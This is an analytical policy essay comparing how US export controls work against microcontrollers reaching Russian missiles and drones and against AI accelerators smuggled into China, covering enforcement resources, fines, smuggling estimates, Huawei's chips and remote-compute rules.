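Measuring signal delay would not locate the chips in a Geran-4. A typical microcontroller has no network connection, and the 20-cent chip from Texas Instruments would need a radio, an antenna and a protected key, which would cost several times as much as the chip. Engineers would also have to make room for these parts in products that use the chip, such as toasters and thermostats. Russia could leave the antenna off. Even if a drone's microcontroller reported its position during flight, the report would come months too late to stop the sale.

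Microcontrollers are hard to trace partly because they are cheap and partly because a chipmaker normally has no contact with them after selling them. A SIM card is also a small, cheap chip, but a phone company gives each card its own number and sees it whenever it connects. When Ukrainian intelligence recovered eight SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025, Yurchenko could report that they came from a Lithuanian operator's prepaid brand and that someone had bought and activated them in 2024. Even the phone company may not know who bought a prepaid card, so the number does not always identify the buyer.

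Many microcontrollers do have a unique number in their memory, and an investigator can sometimes read it even if Russia has removed the printed markings. It would help only if the manufacturer had recorded where each number went. If that cost one cent per chip, the industry would pay:

30 billion chips × $0.01 = $300 million a year

Recording whole reels would be far cheaper. At 3,000 chips a reel, there would be 10 million reels a year, and recording them at ten cents each would cost $1 million. Distributors would have to record which reel each customer's chips came from, even for customers who bought only a hundred. Investigators would then get the 60 names in the earlier example more quickly and more often. They would still have to question those customers, and the intermediaries after them, about later sales.

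## One enforcement agency facing two kinds of trade

Trace requests and location checks produce leads, but someone still has to visit the buyer, stop the shipment or build a criminal case. For American chips of both kinds, that is mainly the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose agents also police exports of aircraft parts, laboratory equipment and guns. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 63 convicted defendants. Of their cases, 28 concerned guns, gun parts or ammunition, two concerned electronic components for Russia, and none concerned AI accelerators.

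### Money, staff and computers

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed its report on chipmakers with one on BIS in December 2024. It found that the agency had a budget of $191 million and that funding for its main export-control work, adjusted for inflation, had hardly changed since 2010. Licence applications, meanwhile, had risen from about 20,000 in 2012 to over 40,000 in 2023. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that funding for the whole agency had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. Both findings can be right, because GAO did not adjust for inflation and part of the new money paid for an office that protects American communications supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, so it is hard to say how many people the agency needs.

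BIS has grown since then. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the figures for the whole agency. The enforcement figures come from two officials' testimony to Congress, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) and *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

| | 2024 or 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $191 million (2024) | $235 million | $450 million |
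| Enforcement | $87 million (2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 11 export control officers (2024) | 25 | 65 |

Kessler, who runs BIS, said its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Congress may not agree to the whole increase. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and got $235 million.

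BIS has also lost experienced people. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported staff turnover of nearly 20%, and an earlier Reuters report described vacant posts for export control officers in China. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported allegations, which more money would not settle, that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI.

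The Senate subcommittee's staff found that the agency's main computer systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time and could not mark a case as related to Russia. A search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". Investigators kept case files in a separate system that could not search the text inside a document. BIS estimated that modernising its systems would cost $100 million.

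The enforcement agency's poor computers probably do more harm to the controls on Russia than to those on China. To find a Hong Kong trader supplying parts to Russia, an analyst may have to match misspelled names and shared addresses across hundreds of thousands of customs records. But a customer that buys $2.5 billion of servers from one manufacturer is visible in that manufacturer's accounts.

### How many transactions make up $1 billion

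Russia's high-priority imports between January and October 2023, machine tools included, were worth $8.77 billion according to the Kyiv School of Economics' *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), or about $11,000 per transaction:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $11,000 = about 91,000 transactions

One failed order was for 750 AI servers, at a price of about $170 million. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China.

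$170,000,000 ÷ 750 = about $227,000 per server

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $227,000 = about 4,400 servers

An inspector visits buyers, though, so the number of orders matters more than the number of servers. Smaller orders from earlier cases show how much the answer varies:

| Kind of transaction | Value | Number in $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average Texas Instruments order through a large Russian distributor | $1,500 | 667,000 |
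| Average Russian import of high-priority goods | $11,000 | 91,000 |
| Earthmade's order of 27 servers | $7.6 million | 132 |
| The order of 750 servers | $170 million | 6 |

BIS sometimes sends a team of two agents to a country where it has no resident officer, and the team checks 25 to 30 companies in a week. At that rate, one team would need about five weeks to visit the buyers behind 132 server orders and more than 60 years to visit those behind 91,000 transactions.

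Nobody knows in advance which orders will end up in Russia, and Texas Instruments alone handles about 4 million orders a year. To check the buyer on each of those orders, BIS would need about 2,900 two-agent teams, or 5,800 agents.

The same calculation for accelerators gives a manageable number of inspection teams. Nvidia took in $47.5 billion in its latest quarter from data-centre customers outside the largest cloud companies. If every order were worth $7.6 million, that would be 6,250 orders in the quarter, which 18 teams could check. This estimate is rough because orders vary in size, many of the customers are in the United States, and a data centre takes longer to inspect than an office. But BIS would still need tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, not thousands.

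BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment. A pre-shipment check normally follows a licence application, and a company in Hong Kong can buy most ordinary chips without a licence. Licence requirements are expanding for accelerators, however. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the November rule that added a licence requirement for five more countries, which gives BIS a chance to check buyers there before shipment.

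Server orders also leave time to check the buyer, whereas a distributor can ship a hundred power modules the day someone orders them. The supposed Thai buyer of the 750 servers paid a deposit of more than $20 million in January 2024, three months after ordering. When the buyer asked the seller to copy two associates into an email, the seller noticed that one of them had a company in China, and found it "odd" that the list included nobody from the Thai company. In February the chipmaker tried to verify the end user and failed, and the sale collapsed. An order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company failed later that year. Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks worked well, but Megaspeed had passed those checks.

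BIS can check only a few buyers of cheap chips, without knowing whether they are the right ones. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years it made 1,304 checks related to Russia, but only five in Armenia and none in Georgia, where chip imports had surged. In about a quarter of all BIS checks, the inspector finds a violation or can't rule one out, so more visits to those two countries would probably have uncovered problems.

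### Fines and prison sentences

BIS says that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Two cases accounted for about $249 million of the roughly $279 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 fiscal year. In one, Cadence Design Systems had supplied chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. The other was a fraud case involving helicopter parts for the Philippines. The remaining cases brought in about $30 million, roughly a third of what enforcement cost.

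This weakens Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's argument, reported in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), that new agents would pay for themselves. They might if BIS keeps fining large companies, as it did again in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment sent to China. But agents who had to cover their costs would have little reason to pursue small dealers in microcontrollers.

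Fines over Russia have been much smaller by comparison. YAC News, citing a law firm's count, reported six corporate penalties since January 2025 that totalled $5.6 million, and two of those also involved China. The bureau's list for the first nine months of 2025 has three such penalties, over machine-tool parts, refiner plates and a business jet, and none over chips. The last penalty on the bureau's list for sending electronic components to Russia was against Integra Technologies in December 2024. The Justice Department disbanded its task force on Russian sanctions and export cases in February 2025, so the low total probably reflects a change in priorities as well as the difficulty of the work.

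The fines look less lopsided relative to the value of the goods. The table uses the annual report of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and, for Bosch, a June announcement by the agency (BIS, 2026).

| Company | Goods and destination | Value | Civil penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integra Technologies | Transistors and related parts, Russia | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 0.5 |
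| Andritz | Refiner plates, Russia | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 0.5 |
| Bosch | Sensors and software, Huawei | $72.4 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
| Cadence | Chip-design tools, Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |

BIS could have sought about $35 million from Integra for its 94 violations. The maximum fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. BIS settled for $3.3 million and suspended $1.5 million of that.

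BIS was much harsher with Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, which paid $4.25 million, or nearly $2,600 per item, for sending about 1,650 power controllers and similar items to Huawei. Penalties for selling cheap chips can therefore be severe, at least when the seller is an American company that knew where the chips were going.

Peters asked Congress for higher maximums and noted that the limit for illegal arms exports is about $1.2 million per violation. A higher fixed sum would mainly affect small orders, for which the present maximum is already hundreds of times the value of the goods. The maximum for Earthmade's $7.6 million order is $15.2 million, twice its value, so Congress would have to raise that multiple to allow larger fines for orders of this size.

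Prison may worry an individual smuggler more than a fine. Conspiring to break export-control law carries up to 20 years for either kind of chip, but courts have imposed much lighter sentences in the Russian cases. Nikolay Goltsev, who conspired to send Russia components used in drones and guided missiles, got 40 months. Nikolay Grigorev got four years' probation and a $150,000 fine in a case over electronic components. In the Hao Global accelerator case, the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* lists maximum sentences of 10 years for the company's owner and 20 for another defendant. Few accelerator cases have reached sentencing, so these maximums are a poor guide to the sentences judges will impose.

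### Profit against risk

One of the men accused over the 750 servers allegedly described the business in a draft message as "millions of dollars in profits per order". By comparison, the usual mark-up on an average order of Texas Instruments parts is about $430.

Suppose a dealer buys servers for $50 million and sells them for $70 million. If caught, the dealer loses the $20 million profit and pays a fine. Leaving prison aside, the deal stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches:

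Profit ÷ (profit + fine)

With the maximum fine of $100 million: 20 ÷ 120 = 17%

With a fine of half the goods' value: 20 ÷ 45 = 44%

Epoch AI guessed that investigators detect about 25% of accelerator smuggling. If that is right, the maximum fine would deter this dealer, but a fine at the rate that Integra and Bosch paid would not. For a small order of cheap chips, the maximum of $374,000 is so large that a risk of about one in 900 would be enough:

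430 ÷ (430 + 374,000) = 0.1%

Many of the people who still sell chips to Russia are in Hong Kong or mainland China, where BIS cannot easily collect a fine, so the size of the fine hardly matters to them.

### Where the agency's powers end

American export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, so a Hong Kong company that resells a controlled American chip to Russia without a licence breaks American rules even if it has no office there. But BIS agents cannot search the company's warehouse or arrest its owner, and the Hong Kong authorities will not do either for them. Agents who visit a foreign company rely on it to let them in and show its records. If it refuses, BIS can put it on a list and tell sellers to be careful.

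Prosecutors often have to wait for a suspect to travel, so a dealer who never leaves Hong Kong runs much less risk. Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, over the 750 servers on March 20, 2026. Agents arrested him two days later, and he appeared before a judge in California the day after that.

The Entity List does not depend on arrests, but BIS must keep adding to it. According to Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, in April 2024 it included almost 250 companies and people in third countries with links to Russian evasion. YAC News reported that on November 25, 2026, BIS listed seven companies for allegedly diverting advanced computing chips, its first additions in more than a year. Listing should hurt accelerator smugglers more than parts traders, who can easily start again under a new name.

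Other governments can act where BIS cannot. BIS says recent US trade agreements require partners to align their export controls with US controls and cooperate on enforcement. This should help more with accelerators than with Russia's chips. Singapore and Taiwan have already brought accelerator cases and Malaysia is investigating, but Russia's chips mainly pass through places that have no intention of joining the controls.

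### Which proposals would help with which trade

The 2027 budget request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 57 people to find leads and support prosecutions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The agents would be most useful against accelerator smuggling, where a few hundred visits could cover a large part of the trade. BIS officers based abroad carried out about 1,600 checks in 2025. If checks rose in proportion to the planned increase from 25 officers to 65, there could be about 4,200 a year. That would be enough to check every large data centre in South-East Asia several times, but less than 5% of the transactions in $1 billion of Russian imports.

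For microcontrollers, BIS would get more from better software and more analysts, though agents would still have to follow up the analysts' findings. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* estimated in 2022 that spending $25 million a year on technology and analysts would produce so many new suspects that BIS would also need 48 more enforcement staff. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* describes a system BIS has since introduced to help it screen all of its roughly 40,000 yearly licence applications instead of about 800. The system does not help with sales that don't require a licence application.

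Informants could help BIS police both trades, and they can report on a Hong Kong warehouse that BIS has no power to search. The Daily Signal reported that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement about the 750-server scheme. In the microcontroller trade, someone emailed Texas Instruments a warning about a distributor's customer. Grunewald and Fist wanted BIS to pay for such information. If it paid 10% of any fine, someone who exposed a case like Applied Materials' would receive $25 million, and a case like Integra's would bring $330,000. A clerk at a Hong Kong parts trader would get nothing, because BIS would probably never collect a fine, so BIS would need to offer a fixed reward in such cases. Paying $10,000 to stop a trader who sends Russia $2 million of chips a year would be good value, though the trader's customers might soon find another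 supplier.

BIS could also allow sales only through distributors and carriers it had approved. This is practical for accelerators because there are few server makers and a server is hard to ship unnoticed. An approved carrier could confirm delivery to the declared data centre, but it could not stop the owner from hiring another carrier a month later. Texas Instruments, which makes microcontrollers, already sells through only eight authorised distributors, yet its chips are still diverted through the distributors' customers and its own direct customers. To prevent this, BIS would have to approve resellers too, and thousands of small firms that deal honestly in surplus parts would need its permission to stay in business.

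The Senate subcommittee wanted BIS to require American chipmakers, which make the first sale, to adopt specific safeguards and undergo regular independent reviews, under rules modeled on those for money-transfer businesses. It also wanted BIS to bring "knowing" cases against companies that ignore obvious warning signs, which BIS admitted it had never done.

BIS defended its voluntary approach by arguing that companies respond faster to requests than to regulations, and that manufacturers and distributors need different rules. It also worried that the subcommittee's questions might discourage companies from cooperating. The subcommittee cited foreign bribery in response. The largest American penalty for it had been $44 million until Siemens agreed to pay $800 million in 2008, after which many companies invested heavily in compliance.

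Legal obligations on sellers would help most in the microcontroller trade, because only the sellers can screen millions of orders. They would help less against a scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro, in which a senior insider worked to defeat the company's own checks. Accelerators therefore also need government inspection, which is feasible because there are few enough orders.

New duties would also create work for small distributors that have no export lawyers. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, notes that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while it stresses enforcement. BIS still answered 35,516 enquiries by phone and email in 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before. But a distributor's staff won't think to call unless they recognise that an order looks suspicious, and training could teach them what to look for.

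## How much leakage defeats each control

Even with several times its present staff, BIS would miss some shipments of both microcontrollers and AI accelerators. How much those shipments matter depends on how many chips the buyer needs. A missile factory needs a few dozen foreign chips for each missile and gains little from extras, while a company that trains AI models can use almost every accelerator it can get.

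### Foreign parts in missiles and drones

In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component. By August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 systems, about 29 per system, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. The two counts don't show whether Russia has become more dependent on foreign parts, because RUSI counted each kind once, however many weapons contained it.

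One Kh-101, a cruise missile that Russian bombers launch, contained 31 foreign components, according to CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. Ukrainian intelligence estimates in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) put the production target at 80 a month:

80 missiles × 31 components = 2,480 components a month

If the parts were all the same small chip, they would fit on one standard reel of 3,000. Drones need far more parts in total because Russia makes so many drones. The table combines NV's production figures with the nearly 100 foreign parts that Ukraine found in a Geran-4 drone. For the other missiles, 200 parts is a deliberately high guess.

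| Weapon | Made per month | Foreign parts in each | Foreign parts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 missiles | 80 | 31 | 2,480 |
| Iskander-M, Kalibr and RM-48U missiles | 134 | 200 | 26,800 |
| Geran-2 and jet-powered drones | 6,000 | 100 | 600,000 |
| **Total** | | | **about 630,000** |

These weapons would use about 7.6 million parts a year. Even if every part were a microcontroller, that would be only about one in 4,000 of the 30 billion microcontrollers the industry ships each year. At $30 each, the parts would cost $227 million, or roughly 2% of what Russia was spending on high-priority imports in 2023.

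The import total covers more than chips, so missiles and large drones take more than 2% of Russia's chip imports. Russia also needs chips for radios, small drones, armoured vehicles and civilian industry. But if the missile and large-drone factories get first choice, the allies could block most of Russia's chip imports without stopping production of those weapons.

A shortage of one particular part could do more damage than a general shortage. Suppose a Kh-101 factory has a 99% chance of getting each of its 31 foreign parts in a given month. If the chances are independent, it will have all of them in only 73% of months:

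0.99³¹ = 0.73

The factory can protect itself by keeping spares. If each missile uses one chip of a given type, a year's supply is 960 chips, which would cost $28,800 at $30 each. The chips can also be very old. Investigators found AMD chips from 1996 and a Texas Instruments processor dated 1986 in the debris of an Iskander, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Failed to Achieve Import Substitution for Kinzhal Missiles* (2026).

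Drone factories probably have smaller reserves relative to their needs than missile factories do. A year's supply would be about 7 million parts, and some of the chips in the Geran-4 were only months old when Ukraine shot it down. An interruption of a few months might hurt drone production more than missile production.

The production figures show little sign of such an interruption. Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia made 87 Kh-101s in July 2026 against a target of 72, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track*. In November, Ukraine's defence ministry said Russia was making a ballistic missile every five hours, or about 144 a month (RBC-Ukraine's *One ballistic missile per five hours*). Ukraine has reason to stress the threat because it is asking for interceptors and tighter sanctions. Russia might have made even more missiles without the controls, but factories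 that beat their targets are evidently getting enough chips to meet them.

### Russian, Chinese and salvaged substitutes

Russia has tried to replace some American chips with its own. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told Militarnyi that the onboard computer of a Kinzhal ballistic missile shot down in May 2026 contained Texas Instruments processors, although Russian developers had tried to switch to domestic chips in 2023. He concluded that the Russian chips had not performed well enough.

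In October, ZN.ua and other Ukrainian outlets carried a broader account, which dates the failed switch to 2025 and describes a large-scale return to American chips in 2026. The two dates may refer to different missiles. The physical evidence that Vlasiuk described came from one model of computer, so it supports the claim about the Kinzhal much better than the claim about Russian missiles in general. Russia suspended Kinzhal production in April, and NV attributed this to poor accuracy in combat, but nobody has shown that Russian chips were to blame.

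Chinese chips are a more practical substitute. GigaDevice, a Beijing company, sells microcontrollers with the same pin layout as some popular STMicroelectronics models. An engineer can often put one on the same circuit board, though the program may need changes and the result needs testing. This is easiest for simple jobs such as controlling a drone's motor. Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, quotes Vlasiuk as saying that American parts are especially common in ballistic missiles because these are "especially demanding in terms of quality".

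New weapons are a better test of the substitutes than old ones, because their designers can choose any chips. In November 2026 Ukraine reported that 52 of the 93 foreign parts in a new Russian mini cruise missile were American (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*). The designers may have preferred the American parts for their quality, or because they knew them and could still buy them. Either way, after four years of controls they saw no need to avoid American parts.

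CEPA cited Ukrainian experts who estimate that about 70% of the Western-branded parts in Russian drones are genuine chips, made legally for the world market. The rest are counterfeits or chips that contract factories made without the brand owner's permission. An unauthorised chip from the same production line may work just as well as a legal one, so the share of poor parts may be below 30%.

Russian engineers also reportedly take chips out of imported dishwashers and refrigerators. CEPA suggested that appliance makers design circuit boards that are hard to reuse. But a factory that needs hundreds of thousands of parts a month would find it much easier to buy new chips from Hong Kong at 40% above the normal price than to dismantle enough appliances, then remove and test their chips. Salvage could still help when a factory needs a few dozen of one unusual part.

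Russia can get even Nvidia processors when each weapon needs only one. TechRadar reported that Ukraine had recovered a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and drones, from the wreckage of an S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. Such modules cost hundreds of dollars and fit in a coat pocket. Training a large AI model, by contrast, takes thousands of much bigger processors.

### What smuggling has added in China

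Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 is three times the computing capacity of all the H20s that China legally imported before the 2025 restrictions. Epoch AI also wrote that the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of alleged diversions equal roughly a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. China's other capacity was therefore about 1.13 million, and smuggling made up the following shares of the total:

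| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Total in China | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.42 million | 20% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.79 million | 37% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.73 million | 59% |

By the median estimate, smuggling increased China's computing capacity by more than half, from about 5% of the world's total to about 8%. This is a serious failure for a control meant to limit that capacity, even though the smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's total.

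The same 660,000 H100-equivalents were comparable to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American AI company, at the time. The smuggled chips went to internet companies, cloud providers, an appliance maker and many others, and no single Chinese company is known to have had anything close to that many. To train one very large model, a company needs its accelerators in one place or in a few places with very fast connections.

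When xAI opened its first large cluster in Memphis in 2024, it had 100,000 H100s. The smuggled chips could have filled six such clusters, and Company-1's alleged purchases alone had more computing capacity than one of them. But clusters have since become much larger. The plans announced in 2025 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, allowed for about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

400,000 chips × 2.5 = 1,000,000 H100-equivalents

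One such site would have about 50% more capacity than all the chips thought to have been smuggled into China in two years. Smuggling has therefore probably supplied enough chips to train strong models, but not enough to match the largest American clusters.

The computing capacity a leading AI company needs also keeps rising, whereas a Kh-101 missile will need the same 31 foreign components next year. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. If everyone else's purchases of computing capacity doubled every year while smugglers brought in a constant amount, the smuggled amount would halve each year relative to those purchases.

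Licensing decisions can matter as much as smuggling. About 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, and each counts as one H100-equivalent on Epoch AI's measure. If Washington and Beijing both let them into mainland China, they would add nearly as much computing capacity as the median estimate of what smugglers supplied in two years.

### Huawei's accelerators

China's best-known alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to market research reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

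Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China, down 44%. That seems high given how few licensed chips it could sell there. TechNode did not list the models, so the number may include many weaker chips that need no licence.

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's. By Huawei's own specifications, the Ascend 910C, its main model in 2025, can do about 80% as many operations per second as an H100. The 950PR, a 2026 model intended partly for running trained models, can do about 50%. Depending on the mix, Huawei's shipments in those six months were worth roughly:

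572,000 × 0.5 = 286,000 H100-equivalents

572,000 × 0.8 = 458,000 H100-equivalents

These figures for Huawei would be lower if some of the chips were older Ascend models. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought an average of 240,000 H100-equivalents into China per half-year in 2025, so Huawei is probably now a larger source of computing capacity for China than smuggling was then. But Huawei is still small next to Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to October 2026 would have bought about 3.6 million H200s, nearly eight times the higher six-month figure for Huawei.

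Li (2026) found that Chinese companies had taken more than half of the domestic AI chip market but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers have to adapt and test it before it runs well on others. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model (*Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips*, The Irish Times, 2026).

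Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect the Chinese share to rise much further. But market share is a poor measure of success here, because if Nvidia stopped selling in China, Chinese companies would have the whole market without making one more chip.

Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, connects 384 of the 910C. Nvidia's comparable system of that time had 72 Blackwell chips. In trillions of 16-bit operations per second, their maximum speeds were:

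Huawei: 384 × 780 = about 300,000

Nvidia: 72 × 2,500 = 180,000

Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to get about 1.7 times the speed, and its system used far more electricity. A data centre operator can accept that if power is cheap, but a missile designer usually can't replace one good signal processor with five poor ones, because they don't fit and the calculation has to finish on time.

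But Huawei needs machinery and high-bandwidth memory to make those extra chips, and other American controls restrict both. If those controls fail, China will depend much less on smuggled accelerators. Russia's chip industry is in a weaker position. In *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, Miller found little evidence that its attempts to increase production were succeeding, probably because the controls limit its access to Western tools and materials.

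### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can also train a model on rented accelerators in another country, without moving them across a border. It sends its data and programs over the internet and copies the finished model back to China.

Russia can't replace a missile's guidance computer with rented computing power, because the computer has to read the sensors and adjust the fins many times a second, even when the missile has no radio link or Ukraine is jamming the link. An engineer can rent computing power to design a missile, and an operator can steer some drones from far away, but every missile and drone still needs chips on board.

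Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent American chips abroad, subject to some limits on use and checks against sanctions lists. According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on November 19 was meant to stop them from using remote computing to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster says exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

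The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. At about 15,800 for each H200, that equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H200s

A data centre at the limit would hold 95 eight-chip servers and use about one megawatt of power. Smaller data centres can still rent to Chinese customers without meeting the new licence requirement, which leaves room for research and modest commercial projects. Chinese companies would need about 870 separate data centres to rent 660,000 H100-equivalents while staying below the limit at each one. The rule also adds together the capacity of data centres that work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large cluster between several buildings.

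The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers later, so one that bought accelerators for Malaysian companies cannot simply switch them to a large Chinese customer. Operators that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

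The new rule will be difficult to enforce in other ways. A Chinese company could rent through a front company, and neither a server count nor a location check would reveal it. BIS would need to know who is paying for the computing and who receives the results. But the operator can cut off a suspicious customer the same day, which is impossible when the server itself has already reached Shenzhen.

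If Chinese companies were already renting a lot of capacity abroad, the control on physical shipments had less effect than the smuggling figures suggest. If the November rule works, some of those companies will probably try to buy more smuggled chips instead.

### The argument from the Cold War

People who doubt that the chip controls can work often point to CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used this informal body to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that compares CoCom with today's controls on China, argues that goods in a globalised economy get past such barriers.

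The Soviet Union found ways around CoCom. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were stealing foreign technology. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The US Defense Department calculated that such efforts had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

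A lead of four to six years is still large, so supporters of export controls can cite the same history. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that CoCom had "probably" helped to delay Soviet military progress. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the weakness of the Soviet economy, which struggled to use the technology it obtained. China is much better at using the technology it obtains, so the same amount of leakage could help it more.

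But much of what the Soviet Union wanted was knowledge or production equipment. One milling machine can make propellers for many submarines, and one stolen design can help engineers build thousands of chips. An H200 provides a fixed amount of computing power, and having one doesn't enable a Chinese factory to make another. The Cold War comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about the controls on chipmaking machinery, which limit what Huawei can produce, than about the controls on finished accelerators.

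*Hard Then, Harder Now* also argues that export controls tend to expand, which makes them harder to enforce and strains alliances. The chip controls have followed this pattern since 2022 and now cover most buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Each extension closed a gap but gave more foreign companies a reason to want chips that Washington doesn't control.

### Cost, delay and scale

Miller defends export controls on more modest grounds. Russia can't be cut off completely, but the controls have repeatedly forced it to find new suppliers and to pay nearly twice as much for chips as before the war. Miller argued that this is probably as frustrating for the people who supply Russian missile factories as it is for the Western governments that have to keep finding the new routes.

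The extra cost per missile is tiny. If the 31 foreign components in a Kh-101 used to cost $20 each, doubling their price would add $620 to a weapon that probably costs over a million dollars. Delay is a stronger argument for controls, since a late part can stop a production line, but a factory can cheaply stockpile a year's supply of the chips it needs most.

Higher prices and delays both matter more for accelerators. If smuggling adds about $15,000 to the price of an H100, as the brokers' deals suggest, 100,000 of them would cost an extra $1.5 billion. A large Chinese internet company could pay that, but it would get fewer chips for its budget. Delays also do more harm because accelerators soon fall behind newer models. Nobody would choose ten-year-old accelerators to train a leading AI model, whereas a processor from 1986 can still work in a missile.

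The best argument for the AI controls is that partial success is useful. If BIS had stopped half of the estimated smuggling, China would have had 330,000 fewer H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 18% less computing capacity. Russia might have made just as many missiles even if the allies had stopped half of the chips going there, because its missile factories could have taken the chips they needed from civilian buyers.

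That argument is about the gap between American and Chinese capacity, so it would hold even if Huawei's output kept growing, as long as Nvidia's customers outside China added capacity at least as fast. *Hard Then, Harder Now* objects that a country can be dangerous without catching up. The Soviet Union was behind in technology from the 1970s but remained a serious military threat.

The objection applies most clearly to military uses of AI that need a fixed amount of computing. Suppose an army needed 500 accelerators to run a finished model that analyses satellite images. Brokers in China told reporters in 2024 that they had handled single orders of 2,000 or more, so one broker could have supplied the whole project. The control on accelerators would hinder that army no more than the control on microcontrollers hinders a Russian missile factory.
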